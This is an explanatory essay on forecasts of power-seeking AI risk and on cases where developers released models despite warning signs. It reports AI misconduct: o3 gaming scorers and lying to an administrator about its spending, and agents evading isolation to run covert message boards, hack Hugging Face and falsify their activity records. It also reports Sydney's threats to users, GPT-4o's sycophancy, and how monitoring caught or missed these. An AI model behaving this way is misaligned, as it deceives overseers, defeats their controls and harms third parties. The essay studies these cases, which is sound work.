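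Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how much time developers would have. Soares thought alignment would take longer than the gap between the first team building a dangerous system and somebody deploying one, though he did not expect it to be harder than any technical problem humans had ever faced. His high probability for premise 3 therefore partly reflects how long he expected developers to wait. Carlsmith expected years of useful work with systems of the relevant kind, and a series of limited releases from which developers would learn. He worried that people who pictured a single "big red deploy button" would misjudge how much evidence developers would have when making each decision.

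Soares thought warning shots would do little good. He argued that they would be rare, because few systems would be capable enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He also expected people to fail to act on any that did occur. Covid-19 had been a warning about pandemics that cost about $10 trillion, he wrote, and he did not believe it would end gain-of-function research, which has few defenders and doubtful benefits, whereas AI would have enormous business interests behind it.

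Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but noted that the public had reacted strongly to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change things, but thought a system was unlikely to do that much harm and then stop.

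They disagree mostly about very large accidents. Neither gave a probability that a company would delay a product after finding a disturbing result in its own tests, though companies face that decision much more often.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment is a company that works with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, started a project to have them review Carlsmith's argument. When the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract.

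Twenty-one superforecasters completed nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. They worked alone at first, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them and they could question each other and change their numbers. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

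| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
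| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Only the September 2022 figures strictly belong to the period before 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, so the forecasters could take it into account in the second. But the final medians for premises 3 and 4 are close to the earlier ones. In both rounds, the superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be hard than Carlsmith did, and that trillion-dollar failures were much less likely to follow. This pattern was stronger in the second round.

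In September 2022, only two of the twenty-one forecasters gave premise 4 a probability as high as Carlsmith's 65%, and seven gave it less than 10%. Among the twenty who scored both premises 3 and 4, the median forecaster gave about an 11% chance that both were true, given premises 1 and 2, compared with Carlsmith's 26%.

The forecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts were more worried than the others about alignment but less worried about damage. Their medians were 65% on premise 3 and 13.5% on premise 4, while the non-experts' median was 40% on both. One expert was certain that alignment would be hard but gave premise 4 only 0.001%. That forecaster resembles Anonymous 1, the engineer who trusted people to correct problems. The groups were small and answers ranged from almost zero to 100%, so the medians could easily have been different.

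If the final 25% on premise 4 is right, the chance that developers deploy misaligned systems could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. A forecaster may have given a low estimate because they expected developers to keep dangerous systems out of use, or because they expected released systems to fail in cheap and manageable ways. The medians don't show which view forecasters held, so the superforecasters' low estimate is weak evidence that they trusted developers.

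Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their skill on questions that would take decades to settle. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, because their agreement would have made him more confident.

Another group's forecasts give some reason for his caution. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity, in which superforecasters and specialists predicted AI progress as well as disasters. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute later checked the short-term predictions. Language models had done much better than expected on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Superforecasters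 had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred, and specialists had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

Those errors were about how fast AI would improve. Premise 4 assumes that APS systems exist, so a forecaster who expected them too late could still be right about what developers would do with them. But the errors weaken the idea that a good general forecasting record makes someone a reliable judge of AI.

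The tournament's superforecasters also gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the specialists gave 12%. Neither figure includes a separate estimate for developers' decisions, so the figures don't show whether the two groups disagreed about developers or about something else. One participant also wrote that there was hardly any argument in his part of the tournament.

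### Does splitting the risk into steps make the numbers too low?

Soares raised the multiple stage fallacy, which applies to the other reviewers as much as to Carlsmith, and calculated how far it could lower an estimate. If forecasters give each step about 50%, an argument with n steps has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) for Carlsmith's six premises and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for Soares's three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them, and Soares suspected that the structure of the argument had produced it.

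Soares estimated the same danger at 77% when he split it into three steps and at 69% when he split it into six. Correct conditional probabilities would avoid this discrepancy. He argued that once the first few steps have come true, many surprises have been ruled out and some common cause may be driving the whole series, so the later steps should be very likely. He suspected that he had not raised his own later probabilities enough.

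Carlsmith had tried to guard against bias by also stating his argument positively, as an estimate of survival. Soares replied that this did not help, because humanity survives in that version if any one premise fails, so giving each of the six premises an even chance produces a 63 in 64 chance of survival. He proposed a survival estimate that instead requires several conditions to hold together. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%. Soares did not hold those numbers himself. He wanted to show that a cautious-looking forecaster can get a frightening or comforting answer by choosing which outcome to break into a list of required conditions.

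Lifland had a related worry about the number of developers. People scoring Carlsmith's premises tend to estimate how likely one particular system is to cause a disaster, but Lifland thought it better to estimate how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer will deploy such a system. That state is much harder to reach when many developers can build one, so very high probabilities for the premises may be reasonable even if they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that this state was important and that his draft could say more about it. He thought Lifland's broader idea of estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, including the misuse of aligned systems.

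Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do require several separate things to happen. Multiplying small probabilities is right, for example, when someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on the next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill is in dividing an argument into its real parts, and a single cause that drives several steps should be its own premise.

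Carlsmith thought his own division into steps was sound. Any account of an AI catastrophe needs the technology to exist and people to lose control of it, and he regarded three steps as close to the minimum. He saw few causes that would link the steps, since how hard alignment is has little to do with how soon APS systems arrive. The best candidates he could name were a very rapid or concentrated rise in AI abilities, general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky "is right about stuff in general". He also pointed out that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions in Soares's chain of survival, so Soares's 22.5% depends on the assumption that all three are necessary, to which Soares had not assigned a probability.

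The superforecasters' estimates partly test Soares's objection. Their final medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%, five times higher, as Soares would expect. This is not conclusive, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's product, even when everyone is consistent. Their form also included a question about the bias Soares describes, which gave them a reason to adjust the direct estimate.

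The objection gives reason to think that some reviewers scored premise 4 too low. It also raises the problem of where to divide the steps. Garfinkel found it hard to judge premises 4 and 5 separately because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or the collapse of a valuable company. He would have preferred to estimate the loss of human control directly. Carlsmith accepted that the step was somewhat ambiguous. After reading Soares, he was also considering raising his probability for premise 5, because a system able to do that much damage might well be able to go further.

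## What developer conduct would count for or against the estimates?

Developers' behaviour can test the estimates for premise 4 only if it is clear in advance which behaviour favours a high estimate and which favours a low one. Otherwise almost any incident can be used to support either. When a company releases a faulty model and patches it a week later, for example, a pessimist can point to the release and an optimist to the patch.

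Even with a clear test, the years 2023–2025 provide only indirect evidence. Carlsmith's estimates run to 2070, and these three years are about a sixteenth of the time between his report and that date. His 65% for premise 4 also assumes that premises 1 to 3 are true, and nobody yet knows whether premise 3 is. A developer that fixes a fault easily may only have shown that alignment is easier than premise 3 states, which would reveal little about what the developer would do if alignment were hard.

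The systems of 2023–2025 were at most borderline APS systems. Carlsmith's definition requires a system to automate a task that confers real power, more or less fully and better than the best humans. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, points out that the human operator still had to guide it. Anthropic also took the possibility of sabotage by its own models seriously enough to write a pilot risk report in 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and an internal Anthropic team endorsed the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the evidence.

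Misaligned AI had not caused anything close to $1 trillion of damage by the end of 2025. The record therefore covers a period when systems were fairly weak and mistakes did relatively little harm. Developers may become more careful as the stakes rise, but they may also have more to gain from a release and find faults harder to detect.

### The deployment step and the harm step

Developers' conduct is mainly evidence about the deployment step of premise 4, and much less about the harm step. If a company releases a model after its testers caught it lying to them, that is evidence of how the company weighs such findings. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could do a trillion dollars of damage, which depends on the system's abilities and on how well banks, hospitals and governments can defend themselves.

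It may be worth estimating developer conduct separately. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that conversations about the chance of an AI takeover often end up focusing on how people would respond to warning signs.

The two steps are hard to separate, because the way a developer releases a system helps determine whether it is misaligned. If an office assistant would seek power only after finding an administrator's password, a company that keeps it away from files containing passwords has deployed a practically PS-aligned system. A description of any release therefore has to include what the system could access and how it was monitored.

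Developers can also reduce the damage after release by monitoring a system, limiting its users or withdrawing it. However, the withdrawals of 2023–2025 are weak evidence about the harm step. A company can replace a misbehaving chatbot with an earlier version, but it would have much more trouble withdrawing a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of a failure that is hard to correct.

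Finally, the critic might say that with so many developers, at least one is almost certain to deploy a misaligned system, so the disagreement is about harm. Some forecasters probably do think this. But anyone who gave premise 4 a low score because they trusted developers disagrees, and we can test that view against what developers did in 2023–2025.

### Three kinds of release

An unaware release, in which the developer does not know about the problem, still counts towards the deployment step, but it is not evidence of how developers respond to warnings. The reason the developer did not know also matters, because a company that ran every standard test and missed a subtle fault has behaved differently from one that skipped the tests to meet a launch date.

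A repaired release, in which the developer finds the problem and substantially reduces it before deployment, counts against a high estimate, provided the repair is real. Carlsmith warned that training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid the lies its trainers can detect. Better evidence of a repair would come from tests the developer did not use in training, and from later models in which the fault does not return.

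A knowing release, in which the developer finds a problem and releases the system with it largely unfixed, is the strongest evidence for a high estimate of the deployment step. Every model has known faults, so the strength of this evidence depends on how serious the fault is. It is stronger if the fault would plausibly get worse as the system became more capable, and stronger still if the developer hid it from users and regulators.

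If a developer delays or cancels a model's public release because of a warning sign, that counts against a high estimate for the deployment step, at least as long as nobody inside the company is using the model for real work.

### What counts as a warning?

Carlsmith's "warning shots" include misbehaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in a contained test. The system must be strategically aware, so he did not think GPT-3 giving false information qualified. Other researchers had disagreed about where to draw this line a few months earlier, in the comments on Evan Hubinger's December 2020 post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*.

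Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, did not expect a warning shot for deception, by which he meant a case where a deployed model deceives people and causes obvious harm in the real world. He thought deceptive systems with similar goals could all wait until they were strong enough to act together. If a model was too clumsy to hide its deception, he wrote, developers would presumably notice during training and "just not deploy that model". This prediction is optimistic because it assumes that developers will act on clear evidence of deception.

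Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, also counted laboratory findings. His test was whether an event could create a consensus among experts. Shah later put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument and got a 3% risk of catastrophe. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the figure should be nearer 4%, because he had probably scored premise 4 too low. He attributed his remaining difference from Carlsmith to his greater optimism about remedies.

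Kokotajlo originally had a stricter definition than Shah, counting an event as a warning shot only if it caused a death or cost millions of dollars. He thought the purpose of a warning shot was to convince people who ignored weaker evidence, and he was confident that there would be plenty of evidence of danger. After Shah explained his definition, Kokotajlo moved towards it, but he still thought it important to separate "strong" warning shots, in which an AI tries to take over the world and fails, from "weak" ones. He expected weak ones to make institutions only moderately more careful, while Shah expected them to make institutions much more careful unless they were already being very careful.

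Kokotajlo also doubted that strong warning shots would come. He argued that sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they have enough support, so a captain may get no warning even if discontent grows slowly. Shah found this plausible for takeover attempts but not for smaller deceptions, since people deceive each other all the time without waiting until they can rule the world.

Shah then gave probabilities for four levels of warning, assuming that progress would be gradual and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage in question. He gave a 95% chance of minor incidents that mostly hurt a company's reputation, such as an assistant lying about being unable to use a scheduling tool. He gave 90% to incidents comparable to crimes such as embezzlement, 60% to major incidents that would be huge news, and 20% to a failed takeover. He thought harmless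 examples had already happened.

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the idea of a "warning shot" is circular, because people infer that an event was a warning shot rather than observe it. By definition, nothing very bad happens in a warning shot, so one person sees evidence of danger where another sees a small bug that engineers can easily patch. His example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which threatened its users in 2023. It obviously could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny and got used to them. He compares this with industrial accidents, where investigators often find a long series of earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because nothing had gone badly wrong.

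An incident in July 2026 supports his view. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Cotra, who helped to investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that 700 had taken part in the attack. But the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that no agent had gone "rogue", because the test was designed to elicit hacking, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

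Cotra and Newport disagree much less about what the models did than about what to call it. A fair test should therefore start from warning signs and record what the developer saw separately from what it concluded. People can still dispute whether a fault is misalignment or incompetence, but the answer will not depend on whether anyone was alarmed.

### How to classify a case

Five questions are enough to classify most cases:

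1. What did the developer know before the release? Only evidence that it had at the time counts. Faults that users discover later are warning signs for the next release.
2. Who knew? If a tester's report never reached the executives, the company may be badly run. If the executives read it and went ahead, they were willing to accept the risk.
3. What did the developer release? The answer should cover who could use the system, what it could access, and whether anyone monitored it. Use inside the company counts if it gave the system real influence.
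4. What changed afterwards? The developer may have withdrawn the system, retrained it, improved its tests or done nothing. It also matters whether the same fault came back.
5. Did the fault involve power-seeking? Attempts to gain access or resources, deceive overseers or avoid shutdown are closer to Carlsmith's concern than flattery or factual errors are.

In a hypothetical case, testers find that a coding assistant cheats on 10% of its tasks by altering the tests that check its work. Managers see the result, retrain the model until the rate is 2%, and publish both figures. This is a repaired release. If they had released the model with a 9% rate, it would have been a knowing release. Neither release should change an estimate of premise 4 very much, because cheating on a test is only weakly related to power-seeking. The case would matter more if the cheating had included hiding evidence from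 the testers.

Some events fall outside the classification. The hacking campaign that used Claude Code was misuse, because people directed the attacks, and Carlsmith's estimate excludes misuse. The Hugging Face attack involved unintended behaviour, but OpenAI had not decided to release the main model involved, so in Carlsmith's terms it was closer to an unintentional deployment. When a case fits two categories, it is best to count it both ways and see whether the overall answer changes.

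### What forecasters should have expected by 2025

Even a high score on premise 4 did not imply a trillion dollars of damage by 2025, so the absence of that damage is almost no evidence against a high score. But if developers' conduct in these years was a fair preview of their conduct with APS systems, forecasters could reasonably have expected a certain pattern of decisions.

| Score on premise 4 | What it implies | Conduct to expect by 2025 |
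|---|---|---|
| 95% | The deployment and harm steps are each at least 95% | Some developers release systems with serious known faults, repairs are often shallow, and safety rules give way under competition |
| 65% | Both steps are at least 65% | Testing reveals many faults and developers fix the blatant ones, but some knowingly release systems with subtler ones |
| 10%, from trust in developers | The deployment step is low | Developers usually repair, delay or cancel systems after warning signs, and even the least careful rarely release them knowingly |
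| 10%, from doubt about the damage | The deployment step may be high | Releases may be as careless as a forecaster at 95% expects, but failures are cheap and people soon correct them |

If developers repeatedly released systems they knew were misaligned, that would count heavily against a forecaster who gave 10% because they trusted developers. It would count little against one who gave 10% because they doubted such systems would do much damage, since that forecaster may agree with the pessimists about how developers behave. If developers repeatedly repaired or cancelled misaligned systems, that would count against the forecasters at 95%, and less strongly against those at 65%.

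Premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems cause the damage, so the conduct of the least careful capable developers matters more than that of the average developer. If 20 companies could build a dangerous system and each had an independent 15% chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. On average, though, 17 of the 20 would not release it. A forecaster who gave a 95% estimate could therefore have expected most developers to be responsible.

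A high risk estimate did not require expecting many alarming warnings. In a comment on Carlsmith's draft, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of catastrophe if APS systems arrived by 2035, and thought that progress would then probably be too fast to allow many frightening warning shots or much time to react. But he also expected plenty of milder evidence that most people would ignore. Frequent mild warnings in 2023–2025 would therefore be consistent with his estimate of the overall risk.

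### Quiet cancellations

Estimating how often developers release systems despite warning signs requires knowing how often they see such signs, and nobody outside the companies knows that. A model's misbehavior in public makes news, but outsiders may never learn that a company dropped a model after a bad test result.

Suppose developers find serious warning signs in ten models. They release four without fixing the problem, repair three and cancel three, so the true rate of knowing release is 40%. If outsiders hear about all four knowing releases, one of the repairs and none of the cancellations, they will count four knowing releases in five cases, or 80%.

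Secrecy can also make developers look better than they are. If a company hides what its testers found, it can release a system it knows is faulty and appear not to have known, and some faults may never become public. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents hacked another company, because outsiders would not otherwise have learned about OpenAI's internal failures. Anthropic found three similar incidents involving its own models only when the attack prompted it to review its data. Cotra worries that companies could paper over such problems in future.

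The number of known warning signs also depends on how thoroughly a company tests its models and how much it publishes, so a developer that tests thoroughly and reports every fault will appear to have more misaligned models than one that does neither. Even published findings can go unnoticed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page system card that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test environment, and that few people paid attention until the attack on Hugging Face.

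A partial remedy is to list major releases, including the uneventful ones, and ask the five questions about each. This avoids selecting cases because they made news, but it still misses cancelled models, which become public mainly through staff accounts, court documents and company reports. One well-documented case of a developer knowingly releasing a misaligned system can prove that this sometimes happens, but the public record is much weaker evidence of how often.

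## When did developers release AI systems despite warning signs?

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft let a limited set of users preview a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Within two weeks, people had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened them. It told one reporter that it was in love with him and tried to break up his marriage, according to *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

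Microsoft had received a complaint about the same behaviour more than two months earlier. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on the company's support forum about a rude chatbot named Sydney. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the conversation turned hostile after Gupta said that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than Bing's AI. When Gupta threatened to report the rudeness, the chatbot replied that no one would listen and "You are irrelevant and doomed." The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the complaint came a week before the launch of ChatGPT and described all the faults that became famous in February.

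There is better evidence that Microsoft knew about the problem than a single forum post, which could have gone unread. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that the conversation took place during Microsoft's own testing in India. Microsoft spent months adjusting its chatbot models to fix such aggressive replies, according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). In Futurism's *Beta Busted*, a company spokesperson described Sydney as an old code name for a chat feature that ran on earlier models, which Microsoft had been testing for more than a year.

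Some staff therefore knew that earlier versions of the chatbot could become hostile toward users. None of these reports shows whether the executives who approved the preview also knew, or whether they believed the tuning had worked.

Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft and its partner OpenAI hurried to reassure the public after the launch. Microsoft also limited how much people could chat with the bot, because long conversations were more likely to go wrong. The harm was mostly distress to users and damage to the company's reputation.

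Microsoft's decision was a failed repair if the company thought it had fixed the fault in the older model, and a knowing release if managers knew that the new model might still abuse people. Either way, Microsoft had spent months on a known problem and did not run enough long conversations before launch to find out whether it remained.

### OpenAI's o3, April 2025

OpenAI knew far more about o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, when it released the model on 16 April 2025. It had given early access to METR and to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and it summarised both organisations' findings in the system card it published that day (OpenAI, 2025).

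METR spent 15 days testing o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and found that o3 sometimes engaged in "reward hacking", which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. In one test, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already worked out the correct answer to compare with the program's output, and o3's program found that answer in the computer's memory and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

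The rate of reward hacking varied greatly by task. OpenAI put the overall rate at roughly 1% of attempts. METR gave more detail in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), and the figures below combine the two accounts.

| What METR asked o3 to do | How often o3 cheated |
|---|---|
| HCAST, a large set of software tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | More than 43 times as often, or about 30% |
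| The RE-Bench task of speeding up a graphics-chip program | Successful tampering in 5 of 24 runs |
| The RE-Bench task with the highest rate | Every run |
| A code-speeding task that the prompt described as helping scientists with real research | 14 of 20 attempts |

METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to bypass. The tasks may also have been harder. The 0.7% figure comes from an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the public version. METR also thought it might have missed many cases. When it compared its two detection methods on runs by an older model, each found cheating that the other had missed.

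These results are hard to explain as misunderstanding. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". Adding instructions to solve a task in the intended way or not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. The prompts about helping scientists were somewhat artificial, so METR could not rule out that o3 would act differently if the stakes seemed real.

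Apollo tested for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal covertly and misleads the people in charge of it. Its researchers give a model a goal and strongly nudge it to follow it, so their tests show what a model can do under pressure, not how often it would do so in ordinary use. In one test, given to o3 and o4-mini, the model had an urgent job to run and a budget of 100 computing credits that it was told not to change. It raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual spending, it falsely replied that it had kept to the original limit and made up another explanation for its success. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for administrator rights, then used it anyway.

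Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but warned that it could cause smaller harms if nobody monitored it. For example, a user might accept faulty code because the model had misreported its mistake. Both new models scored lower on the scheming tests than o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had already released. METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

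OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews dangerous capabilities, decided that o3 did not reach the company's "High" threshold in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Because all three categories concern what a model can do, a tendency to deceive users or tamper with tests did not count towards them. The outside evaluators' findings therefore had no direct bearing on the committee's decision.

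OpenAI had the results before the launch, described the fault in its own document and released the model without fixing it. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour because it let users and researchers take precautions. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from the access OpenAI gave METR and Apollo. OpenAI also ran a detector built by METR on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3 and shared a sample of the model's private reasoning. METR found that the detector could identify reward hacking from that reasoning.

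METR had seen similar behaviour in o1 and in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the fault was not limited to one company. Its impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than its predecessors, but it had not measured rates across models. METR's observations don't show what Anthropic knew when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they aren't enough to classify that release.

METR called the cheating "relatively benign (if annoying)", because o3 described its tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. But METR worried that if a developer penalised every hack that a detector caught during training, the model might learn to cheat in ways that the detector missed. It thought evaluators should look harder for subtle cheating if blatant cheating stopped. Carlsmith had the same worry about training a system not to lie.

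### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, another ChatGPT model, nine days after releasing o3. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

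The fault, a small alignment failure in Carlsmith's terms, came from the training. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures, and for this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

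Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concern was mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but the tests it required before release included none for sycophancy.

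OpenAI's managers therefore had to choose between favourable test results and the unease of their most experienced testers. They relied on the test results, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". In the formula for a developer's decision, the managers assigned a high probability to the model being aligned because of the good test results, and the testers' comments were too vague to lower it much.

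OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. On Sunday night, it changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions, even when the statistics looked good.

The warning in this case was weak. OpenAI did not know the model was sycophantic when it released it, but it knew that people whose judgement it trusted had doubts, and it overruled them without finding out the reasons. A strict reader could call that a knowing release, though a much less serious one than the release of o3.

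OpenAI's account of the episode also helps explain the release of o3. The company wrote that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". The tests that could stop a release were mostly about harm by malicious users, so in April 2025 a bad result for deception carried less weight than a bad result for, say, help with weapons. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Outside evaluators had reported evidence of deception in o3 a few weeks earlier, but it was an embarrassing product failure that led OpenAI to change its policy.

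### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI received its most serious warnings about models it was using internally. In the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, it ran the models without some of the safeguards it applies to its products, to see the full extent of their abilities.

METR had published a general warning shortly before. After examining the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring, its evaluators concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

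OpenAI had also seen more specific signs. It later traced the trouble to training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service. In late May, an internal team saw one agent doing this, along with some cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by the agents took the service down. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed its hacking evaluations.

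Part of the company had received the warning, but the leaders who dealt with the outage and decided whether to carry on either did not know about the message board or did not grasp what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI has acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the attack, and that it should have responded to some of them sooner.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, and within a day one of them had set up a new message board. Over the next five days, the agents that found it exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had unknowingly received impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that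 agents discussed on the board.

The agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models were after the test's solutions, but many agents already had answers that would have passed. They expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

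Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task but joined in anyway, while others refused. METR also found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own activity, and that about 7% of the records it examined contained small falsified passages.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on OpenAI's systems set off an investigation on 19 July, and the next day the company linked the intrusion to its own agents. The agents had obtained limited private data and a range of credentials from Hugging Face, and had used a few accounts on other companies' services. They had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

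METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said the report disclosed any removals important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced its editing.

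### Was it a deployment?

The July attack closely fits Carlsmith's idea of "unintentional deployment". The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and it reached another company's servers without anyone deciding that it should.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had already released, also took part in the attack, and its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. No executive approved an attack, but OpenAI chose to restart the evaluations in July after a team had seen agents get around their restrictions in May. Since internal use can count as deployment, the deployment was partly unintentional and partly careless.

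The case also goes against Carlsmith's expectation that a developer would usually have more control over a system in testing than after release. OpenAI's products had better protection than its evaluations. The company later found that its production version of ChatGPT, with its usual instructions and surrounding software, could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

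### What OpenAI paused, changed and released

OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. The company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let each project resume only after a review. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

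The new rules require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. If the monitoring system raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also began training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. A company that was only managing its reputation could have chosen less expensive measures.

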